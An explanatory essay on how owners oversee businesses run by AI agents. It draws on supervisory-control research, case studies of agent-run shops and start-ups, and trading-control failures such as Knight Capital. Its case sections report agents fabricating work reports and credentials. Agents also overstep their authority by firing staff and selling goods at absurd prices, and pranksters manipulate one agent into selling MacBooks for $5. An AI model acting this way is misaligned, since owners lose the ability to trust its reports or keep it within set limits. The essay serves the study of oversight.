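# Supervising a highly automated business: what the human does and what oversight of many autonomous systems requires

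## From running the work to supervising it

In a highly automated business, software and machines do the daily work and the owner supervises them. In an ordinary small shop, the shopkeeper answers customers, sets prices and pays suppliers, and she knows how the shop is doing because she does this work herself. In an automated shop, AI agents do it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email, payment systems or code, without instruction at each step. One agent replies to customers, another adjusts prices as stock and demand change, and a third matches invoices to deliveries and pays them. The shopkeeper may go a whole day without writing an email or setting a price. But she decided what the agents are for and what they may not do, and she bears the loss if the payment agent pays an invoice twice.

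She has gone from operator to supervisor. An operator does the work or controls the machine directly, step by step. A supervisor sets goals and limits for systems that act on their own, watches them and intervenes when needed. Engineers encountered this change in autopilots, power stations, chemical plants and undersea robots long before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

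### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, did most to describe the new role, which he called supervisory control. In the strict definition given in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it. The computer itself closes the control loop, which means that it senses the state of the process, acts on it and senses the result without waiting for the person. A household thermostat is a very simple example. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and it measures the room temperature and turns the heating on or off as needed.

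The name comes from managing people. A supervisor gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. The more capable the staff, the less she has to be involved. She cannot know everything that is going on, and her work becomes occasional and mostly mental, whereas the operator's was continuous and partly manual.

Supervising AI agents is only partly like managing staff. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that a manager who delegates relies on much that is left unsaid. An employee has absorbed the habits of a trade and a workplace, and the manager can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. An AI agent hasn't had that experience, and there is no guarantee that a conversation will correct its later behavior. So the owner has to write down things that a new shop assistant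 would pick up on the job.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Suppose the shop has too many winter coats. The shopkeeper *plans* when she decides that the coats must go by the end of February and that none may sell below cost. She *teaches* when she turns this plan into instructions for the pricing agent and enters the cost floor in the shop's software. She *monitors* when she checks the day's prices and margins, and perhaps moves the usual discount from 20 to 25 per cent. When a coat that should cost 90 euros goes on sale for 9, she *intervenes* by suspending the agent and correcting the price by hand. She *learns* when she finds that the agent misread a decimal point in a supplier's price list, and explains how to read those lists in next season's instructions.

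The functions form a cycle, and Sheridan and Hennessy describe feedback in it at three speeds. The supervisor makes small adjustments at very short intervals while monitoring. An intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and the supervisor uses what they learn in the next plan only after a still longer one. In the shop, these intervals might be a minute, an afternoon and a year.

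Sheridan himself later expanded the list to six functions, in a text on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), by adding the diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervening. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats just monitoring and intervention as the two basic processes of human oversight. Those two are probably what most people think of when they hear the word "oversight", but for AI agents they may be the wrong functions to focus on. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Checking every reply before it goes out would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if she looks only at monthly patterns, she will miss the one message that gave away a confidential result. They conclude that supervision shifts towards planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

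There is some evidence that people do work this way. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced software developers work for about 40 minutes each on their own tasks with their usual coding agents, then asked them to draw how they had supervised. The process they described resembled Sheridan's cycle, with some changes. Planning included the initial teaching, because a plan in plain language also serves as the agent's instructions. Developers often stopped monitoring and did something else while the agent ran, and they regarded this waiting as a separate stage. They also treated reviewing finished work as separate from monitoring. Some of what they learned went into files that guide the agent on later tasks.

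The researchers had shown the participants Sheridan's scheme before they drew anything, which may have made the drawings more like it. But Park and colleagues also read discussions among developers on Reddit. In the first 30 threads they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. These counts reflect what people write about, in threads chosen because they contained a lot of such talk, so they are weak evidence of how developers spend their hours, but they do fit what the observers saw. It is less clear how far the finding applies to a shop, because developers can run automatic tests on what an agent has made, and there are no such tests for the tone of an apology.

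### Loops and levels

Three phrases describe a person's role in a system's decisions. A person is *in the loop* when the system waits for their approval. For example, a payment agent prepares a transfer and holds it until the shopkeeper clicks to approve it. She is *on the loop* when the system acts on its own but she can interrupt it, as when transfers go out at five o'clock unless she stops them. She is *out of the loop* when she neither approves nor follows what the system does, and learns of the transfers from her bank statement.

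Researchers also say that a person is out of the loop when she has lost track of a system she is supposed to supervise, and so notices faults late and takes over badly. This second sense matters more for what follows. A shopkeeper who approves forty transfers without reading them is out of the loop in this sense, even though the transfers need her approval. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that having a person nominally in the loop does not settle whether there is human oversight.

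There are many arrangements between a person doing everything and a system doing everything. In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of them for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give the best-known version of the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At the lowest level, the person works without help. At the next, the computer offers a full set of options and the person chooses. At successively higher levels, the computer recommends a single option, carries it out if the person agrees, and carries it out unless the person objects in time. Near the top, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the top it acts without telling the person.

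A business can operate at several levels of automation at once. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a designer can automate each of these to a different degree. The pricing agent might collect competitors' prices by itself but only suggest what the shop should charge. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a way to keep people involved, so that they know what is going on and suffer less from being out of the loop.

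For AI agents, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a shorter scale that takes its names from the user's role:

| User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Directs every action |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any point |
| Consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads |
| Approver | Answers when the agent fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs consent |
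| Observer | Reads the activity logs and has an emergency off switch |

The shopkeeper with the automated shop is an approver for some tasks and an observer for the others. The only means of involvement in the observer's row is an off switch, so an observer who dislikes one email can only stop the agent.

### Bainbridge's argument

Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a step up these scales does more than remove part of the person's job. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of that change and of why it can go badly. The five-page paper concerns process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge still calls the person in the control room an "operator", although by then he mostly supervised.

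Her argument starts with the designer, who may well regard people as unreliable and inefficient and so automates whatever can be automated. The person is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, not chosen because people are good at them, and often little thought has gone into how anyone is supposed to do them.

The tasks left to the person are to monitor whether the automatic system works correctly and, if it does not, to take over or call someone who can.

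Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may be a novice again. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm has not had that time, and must take over when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

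Monitoring is harder than it sounds. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Plants tried to keep people attentive by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

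She thought a more serious difficulty was that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task." The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the person, and it now asks the person to check that the system does the job well. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster, the person cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to accept or reject them.

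A good control system can make this worse, because it compensates for a developing fault and hides it until it is too large to control. Her rule is therefore that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also says that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Plants in her day could delay that investment because their operators had once run them by hand. Later operators would not have that experience, and an owner who buys an automated shop without ever having worked in a shop will lack it too.

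The paper is an argument, not an experiment, and parts of it depend on the kind of plant she had in mind. She acknowledges that much depends on how fast the process changes, how often control fails and what a shutdown costs. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommends doing it automatically, which removes most of the trouble with taking over. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, but a shop usually can. If the pricing agent stands idle overnight, the shop loses a few sales. The payment agent is a harder case, since money sent to the wrong account may not come back.

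### How an AI agent differs from a plant

In the plants in Bainbridge's paper, someone could say what correct operation looked like, which was a large advantage over the automated shop. A temperature has a target value that a display can show next to the reading. Baum and colleagues make the same observation about Sheridan's framework, which was developed around physical systems "with clear ground truth". A reply to an angry customer has no target value, so two sensible owners might disagree about whether it was good.

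*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes software that executes a policy from software that generates one. The two differ in when the system's behaviour is settled. If the shop's software reorders candles whenever fewer than ten remain, a person wrote that rule, and anyone can inspect and test it before it runs. If an agent has the goal of keeping the shelves sensibly stocked, it works out what to do as it goes, so no one can inspect its plan in advance. Foster grants that this is a matter of degree and that the agent's permissions still limit what it can do. Those permissions become more important because they are among the few things about the agent that the owner can examine beforehand.

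Agents also differ in their output, which is language or code that a person has to read to judge. Reading takes far longer than glancing at a gauge. A fluent email can promise a refund that the shop does not offer. One developer told Park and colleagues that an agent fills the gaps in a plan by guessing, and that the guesses become visible only at review. Unlike a valve in a chemical plant, an agent is also exposed to language from outside. Foster notes that an agent interprets a stranger's email with the same machinery that it uses for its owner's instructions, so a message from a "supplier" can redirect it.

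Much of what the shopkeeper knows about her shop may come from summaries in which the agents say they have paid invoices, resolved a complaint or corrected the stock. Any of these claims can be false. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguished trust in a system's performance from trust in "its reports on its own performance", but in a plant the report usually came from an instrument, whereas an agent can write a plausible account of work that never happened. Bainbridge passes on a suggestion from two engineers of the period that the main readings should reach the control room by direct wiring, and that computer-generated displays should supply only the detail. In a shop, the closest equivalent is for the shopkeeper to check the bank's own record of a payment herself, without going through the agent.

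The shopkeeper has one advantage over the man in the control room, which is that she can often work without time pressure. Bainbridge ends by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers under those conditions and are less effective when pressed for time. Emails and ledger entries remain available, so the shopkeeper can read yesterday's replies at her own pace, and for many of them a correction today is soon enough.

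## What the owner of an automated business does

Several people and companies have tried to run a business the way the imaginary shopkeeper does, and have described what work was left for them. Most sell AI agents or want to publicize them, so their claims need checking against what other people saw.

### Polsia

Ben Broca launched Polsia in December 2025. It sells AI agents that build and run small online businesses for people who have an idea but may not know how to code. In July 2026 Mint reported that he had 10,000 paying customers, was on track for $10 million in revenue that year and had no employees. AI tools answered his email, helped write and debug the code, signed up subscribers, handled requests and granted refunds.

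Broca (under the name Ben Cera) described his role to Andrew Warner in a February 2026 interview, Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*. That morning, a database problem had briefly taken the website down, and a program that checks the infrastructure every 30 minutes had shown him a red light. He used two AI models to find the fault, had one of them double-check the repair, and released it. He also approved new features, which an agent chose and built from customers' requests. He was considering giving up both jobs by letting agents release emergency repairs without telling him and add features they judged safe.

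Broca did not follow what his customers' businesses were doing. When Warner asked about a sales email that offered to find Tesla deals, Broca didn't recognise it and said he had no time to look at every business. Each of Polsia's thousands of customers owns a small automated business and is responsible for supervising it. For $49 a month, a customer gets one agent task a night and a daily email on what the agents have done. The customer picks the idea and the advertising budget, and can buy extra tasks.

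Warner found several faults just by looking. The agents' tweets were generic and nobody responded to them. During a live demonstration, the system wrote a market report that gave an outdated price of $29 for Polsia itself. The public dashboard showed the names of customers' companies and the subject lines of their emails.

Warner quoted a "run rate" (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) for Polsia of $20,000 in late January and $679,000 a month later. Broca explained that the figure counted all the money flowing through the platform, including customers' own sales, of which Polsia keeps 20 per cent. The best-earning customer business took in about $50 a month. After Polsia's share, its owner would keep about $40, less than the subscription cost, although most of the businesses were only weeks old.

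In March Broca claimed a run rate of $4.5 million. Garfinkle (2026) reported the claim in *The one-person unicorn* and told him that she doubts all such figures from AI start-ups. By May, in Mixergy's *Polsia*, he was claiming $10 million, and Warner asked him about critics who said that many customers soon left and that the service produced "slop". *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*, by henrythe9th, relied on Polsia's own agent for much of its profile of Broca. Most of these figures come from Broca or from software he controls, though the growth may well be real.

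A business with "no employees" may still rely on other people's work. Broca told Garfinkle about a "virtual team" of outside firms, with a law firm and another company for infrastructure. A payroll of one therefore doesn't show how many people a business needs, and neither does any statistic about one-person firms.

### HurumoAI

The journalist Evan Ratliff had less reason to hide faults, because he set up his start-up, HurumoAI, to find out what agents can and cannot do. He told the story in his podcast, *Shell Game*. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes five agents with job titles ranging from co-chief executive to junior sales associate. They had email addresses, phone numbers and accounts on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Ratliff was the other co-chief executive, and he hired a human intern to work under one of the agents.

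In a highly structured setting, the agents built a working prototype within three months. The app wastes time online on the user's behalf and emails a summary. It has some users, but the company had made no money by May 2026.

The agents often reported work that had never happened. Ash, the agent acting as chief technology officer, gave Ratliff a detailed report of a 40 per cent gain in mobile performance when no development had taken place. Kyle, the co-chief executive, invented a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment. The agents' inventions stayed in their memory, and they later recalled them as fact.

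Ratliff caught these inventions by constantly checking whether the work existed. He estimated, without counting, that "10% of the stuff they tell me is completely made up". The exact share may not matter much, because an owner who can't tell which reports are false has to check all of them.

The agents rarely continued a job unless he prompted them, but they could be hard to stop. When he joked about a company offsite, they exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, and spent $30 in usage fees before he shut them down. One agent fired the intern by voicemail and then messaged her as if she still worked there. LinkedIn, whose rules forbid bots, banned all five profiles, though Kyle's gained over 300 connections first.

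Ratliff found agents easier to manage than people in some ways, because they had no personal lives and managing them had no emotional side. But being the only human executive gave him more work. His account may overstate how often things went wrong, since funnier failures probably get more time on a podcast.

### Shops run by agents

The most detailed record comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. In 2025 they put an agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and replied to customers. Andon Labs employees filled the shelves and played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

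Anthropic reports that the shop lost money in this first phase. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. When it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer, employees pointed out that it had no body.

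The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went better. Claudius ran on newer models and could see what each item had cost. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay for anything, so that it had to check with a person before each purchase.

People also had to step in when the agents made mistakes, and often they just happened to be there. The agents were ready to fix a price for onions months ahead until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered someone $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge, and another staff member had to tell it that it could not hire anyone. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee was now chief executive, which the people overseeing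 the project had to reverse.

Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of several companies by August 2025. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), staff could still read almost every customer conversation, and they also reviewed emails, made the final purchases and handled refunds. These checks prevented some serious mistakes. Pranksters copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person had to make the purchase. A reviewer also stopped an email in which an agent asked MIT about licensing algorithms.

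Staff at Andon Labs did not notice for a while that one agent was running a sale it called "Happy Hour." The agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and agreed to supply a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It asked Andon Labs for guidance only after someone questioned whether the business could afford this, and then cancelled the orders. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff stepped in regularly.

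In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full-size shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). SFist (2026) reports that Luna's only instructions were to stay within the budget and make a profit. Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and schedules, and has hired two people. A reporter who visited for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) saw them greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

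Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes its shops and cafés as having no human "decision-makers". In *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post written in the agent's own voice, Luna similarly reports making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turning to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The case of HurumoAI is a good reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own work.

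The founders gave a slightly different account, writing that they were "monitoring every interaction". People also do everything that requires a legal person. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which retells a Bloomberg report, Andon Labs obtained the permits and legally employs the staff, and its team sorts out their pay when Luna cancels a shift.

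Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day. It also bought too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few people on weekends, which it corrected after a discussion with the team. The shop lost about $13,000 early on. Luna estimates that the shop needs to earn about $500 a day to break even, and that half of that goes to rent.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna, the AI store manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that someone first had to remind it of a policy it had written. Andon Labs is the legal employer, so it is responsible for the dismissal regardless of who made the decision. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) says the shop seems to have no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San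 Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a visitor's report that the store had no customers and was losing money fast.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The baristas spotted this and later put Mona's odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that in May the café had taken in a little over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

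About 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent lost track of several orders and noted some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

Customers, colleagues and baristas found many of the faults in these shops, though nobody had assigned them to look. Anthropic's employees were unusual customers because they enjoyed tricking the agent and knew enough to correct it. An owner working alone from home has no such people around, and a customer who gets a $50 item for $5 may not mention it.

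### An inventory of the owner's tasks

Eight tasks recur in these cases. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of what makes each one grow.

| Task | Example | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Andon Labs tells Luna to make a profit | More businesses |
| Granting access and money | Luna gets a budget and a credit card | More agents, mostly at the start |
| Setting limits | Claudius has no means of payment | More kinds of action |
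| Reading summaries | A Polsia customer reads the daily email | More reports |
| Answering escalations | Staff handle refunds for the vending machines | More customers and transactions |
| Checking samples | Ratliff checks whether reported work exists | More output |
| Repairing faults | Broca releases a fix for the database | More separate faults |
| Acting as the legal person | Andon Labs signs the lease and employs the staff | More businesses, contracts and employees |

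Most of these tasks fit Sheridan's cycle of planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Granting money and acting as the legal person fit less easily. The supervisor in a power station was an employee, and the company held the bank account and signed the contracts. The owner of an automated business is the party that the landlord, the bank and presumably the tax office deal with. Some platforms also require a person, as LinkedIn's ban shows. Luna, according to its post, cannot create accounts on some websites even with permission.

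In practice, decisions that a system should have escalated, or handed to a person, often reached the owner by another route. The agents in the onion case identified nothing to escalate, and Ratliff's agents did not tell him that a report was invented. An owner who only responds to escalations will miss cases where an agent fails to detect that it should escalate, so checking samples of the agents' work has to be a separate job.

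### Which tasks grow with the number of agents

Some of the owner's work does not grow with the number of agents. Andon Market needs one lease and one decision about what the shop is for, whether Luna runs it alone or with ten other agents. A single limit can also cover many agents. Andon Labs' rule that a person makes the final purchase applied to all its vending machines, and the company had to write it only once, but someone still has to make each purchase.

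The type of repair depends on whether the agents share the fault. Broca's database problem affected the whole platform, and one fix resolved it. If an agent has promised a customer a Cybertruck, someone has to sort out that particular order.

The owner has more to read and check as the agents produce more, and much of that output never reaches a customer. Andon Labs found it "unsustainable" to read everything, including the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to each other. It handed much of the reading to other AI agents, which search short, overlapping stretches of text for obvious trouble. The checking agents often lack the context to tell whether a claim is true, so the company also has another model read longer stretches of the history from time to time.

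Messages between agents can multiply quickly. If every agent can talk to every other, *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ratliff's five agents formed 10 pairs, and ten agents would form 45. The number of pairs doesn't predict how many messages the agents will send. An owner can reduce the number of pairs by making one agent the lead and having the others talk only to it, so that ten agents form nine pairs. Andon Labs' shops and cafés use a lead agent with sub-agents, according to Lichtenberg.

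Escalations increase with the number of customers, and leaving them unanswered can cause further problems. When Andon Labs' staff were slow to respond to refund requests one evening, an agent acting as chief executive filled its notes with warnings of a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many pointless tasks.

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave its agents a manager that was also an agent, called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled. Cash refused just over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Some mornings the staff found that the two had spent the night writing to each other about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash, which was also another agent for the staff to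 supervise.

At Polsia's size, one person cannot do the reading, because spending one minute on each of 10,000 customers would take about 167 hours every day. Broca leaves the reading to the customers, who might not read their daily email.

These cases show which tasks remain with the owner much more clearly than they show how the owner's hours divide among the eight. Broca gave Warner no breakdown of his day. Ratliff said he had more work but gave no figure. Andon Labs writes of "regular intervention" but does not count the hours, and its staff were also running an experiment, so they probably watched more closely than a shopkeeper would.

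## Setting limits before the systems run

An owner who cannot read everything her agents produce can still set limits, which are rules fixed in advance about what a system may do. Limits work even when nobody is watching. A shopkeeper can set a daily maximum for refunds once, and it will apply overnight and while she is on holiday.

A limit only works if something other than the agent enforces it. Claudius soon reversed its own decision to end discount codes, but it could not make payments because it had no means of doing so. An instruction such as "never refund more than $50" is just part of the text an agent reads, and a persistent customer may talk the agent out of it. If the payment software rejects every refund above $50, the customer cannot get a larger one even by persuading the agent.

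### Kinds of limit

| Kind of limit | What it bounds | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Total money over a period | Refunds stop at $1,000 a day |
| Rate limit | Number of actions over a period | At most 10 refunds an hour |
| Restricted access | Accounts, data and tools within the agent's reach | The pricing agent cannot use the bank account |
| Forbidden action | Particular actions, whatever their size | No sale below cost |
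| Approval threshold | Size of the actions an agent may take alone | A person must approve any payment above $500 |
| Automatic stop | How long a system keeps running after a warning sign | Price changes stop if the day's margin turns negative |

A spending cap applies only to a set period, so if it resets every midnight and a fault lasts a week, the business can lose seven times the cap. Adding up the spending also takes time, and money keeps going out meanwhile. The caps described in Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, which apply to software that uses Google's Gemini models, have a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for the overrun. A cap also limits only the spending it counts, so a cap on the fees for running an agent does not restrict the refunds that the agent gives.

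A rate limit slows a fault down, which gives the owner more time to notice it. It does not help against one very bad action, such as when an Andon Labs agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 in a single sale.

Restricted access can break down when agents work together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the "confused deputy" failure, in which an agent that lacks a permission asks another agent that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as authorised. For example, a pricing agent with no access to the bank might get the payment agent to send money. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action and narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another.

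A list of forbidden actions blocks only the ones the owner thought of. She can instead list what the agent may do and block everything else. This also blocks harmful actions she didn't foresee, along with any useful ones she forgot to list.

Approval thresholds don't cover small actions, so five payments of $400 can go through without approval when one payment of $2,000 would need it. Thresholds also depend on a person reading each request, and people who get too many may approve them unread or turn the requests off.

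An automatic stop has to reach everything that is running. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent may have launched sub-agents, which can keep running after that agent is shut down. They recommend that shutting down an agent also stop every sub-agent below it, and that every agent have a time limit after which it stops anyway. A stop can also leave a job half done, such as when a customer has been charged but nothing has shipped.

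### How much a fault can cost

A simple formula gives the exposure, which is the loss that builds up before a fault stops:

Loss before a stop = actions per hour × loss per action × (hours to notice + hours to stop)

If a cap is lower than this figure, the loss is the cap.

Suppose the refund agent starts making 40 wrong refunds an hour at $50 each, just after the shopkeeper has gone to bed, so the shop loses $2,000 an hour. She notices after 8 hours and takes another half hour to stop the agent, so the fault costs 8.5 × $2,000 = $17,000. Almost all of that is lost before she notices. Stopping the agent instantly would save only $1,000, but noticing after one hour would cut the loss to $3,000.

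A $1,000 cap on refunds stops the agent after 20 refunds, or half an hour, without her having to wake up. A ten-minute delay like Google's would add about $333 to the loss. But the cap blocks valid refunds as well as wrong ones, so customers with good claims have to wait until she wakes up.

Now suppose she has 20 refund agents, each with a $1,000 cap. Agents that run on the same model with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistakes, and if all 20 develop the same fault, she can lose $20,000. She therefore also needs a total cap, perhaps $3,000 for all 20. The separate caps are still useful because they keep one faulty agent from using up the whole amount.

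The formula applies only when losses build up steadily and she can count them in money. If an agent emails the customer list to a stranger, the first email does most of the harm, so the rate and the time to notice make little difference.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes. At the time, Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, investigated and published a detailed account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

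Knight's automatic router, SMARS, took in a "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had filled the parent. The servers still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped Power Peg's child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

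In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, or yes/no setting, that had formerly switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

When the programme started, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and over 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

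From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. While trying to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven good servers, and Power Peg started up on those as well.

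In the refund example, nearly all the loss comes from the hours before anyone notices. At Knight, people saw the symptom almost at once, but the loss grew because they could not find the cause and did not disconnect the router. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute while the fault ran. An automatic stop at the $2 million limit would probably have prevented most of it, without anyone having to know what Power Peg was. The SEC also says Knight lacked a simpler control, a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it.

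Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks generated prices from test data left over from a weekend exercise. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not broadly review whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The SEC adopted the rule in 2010, after the "flash crash" of 6 May, when the Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points in a few minutes and quickly recovered much of the loss (Fortune, 2016).

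The rule covers brokers and dealers with direct access to a market, whether a person or a program places the orders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), such a firm must have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- reject orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, one by one or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates
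- block trades that a person is not allowed to make, and let only approved people and accounts use the trading systems
- send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately

The firm must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, but it may assign some regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker or dealer. It must describe the controls in writing, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify every year that they comply.

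A shopkeeper could adopt much of this. Her 20 refund agents need a total cap, like the firm-wide threshold. Exclusive control would mean that neither an agent nor a customer could change a limit. The yearly review is less reassuring, because the rule was already in force when Knight's router, SMARS, failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself went wrong.

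The rule lets firms choose their own limits. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares on a typical day. Some of its other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and it cut these to 50,000 after the investigation began. In May 2013, shares in Anadarko Petroleum fell from more than $90 to 1 cent in less than a second after a Merrill trader entered a second sell order without cancelling the first. Fortune reports that the second order was for 150,000 shares and that Merrill's controls would have allowed 10 million.

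It may matter who chose these thresholds. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* notes that senior managers of the business units selected many of them, and a low threshold would have held up their own units. The owner of an automated shop is in the same position, since she sets the limits and also loses the sales they block.

Citigroup's London trading arm had tighter controls in 2022, but they only partly worked. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares made a typing error and created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, which regulates financial firms in Britain, automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The software checked parts of the order but had no block on its total value. According to the Bank of England, it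 showed the trader a single pop-up with 711 alerts, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Of these alerts, 65 were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The trader dismissed all the others without reading them, which the software allowed.

### What limits miss

Someone has to think of a limit before it can prevent harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how the system from Anthropic's office shop ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal. The system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A spending cap would have limited the loss, but few owners would think to prohibit orders of live fish in advance.

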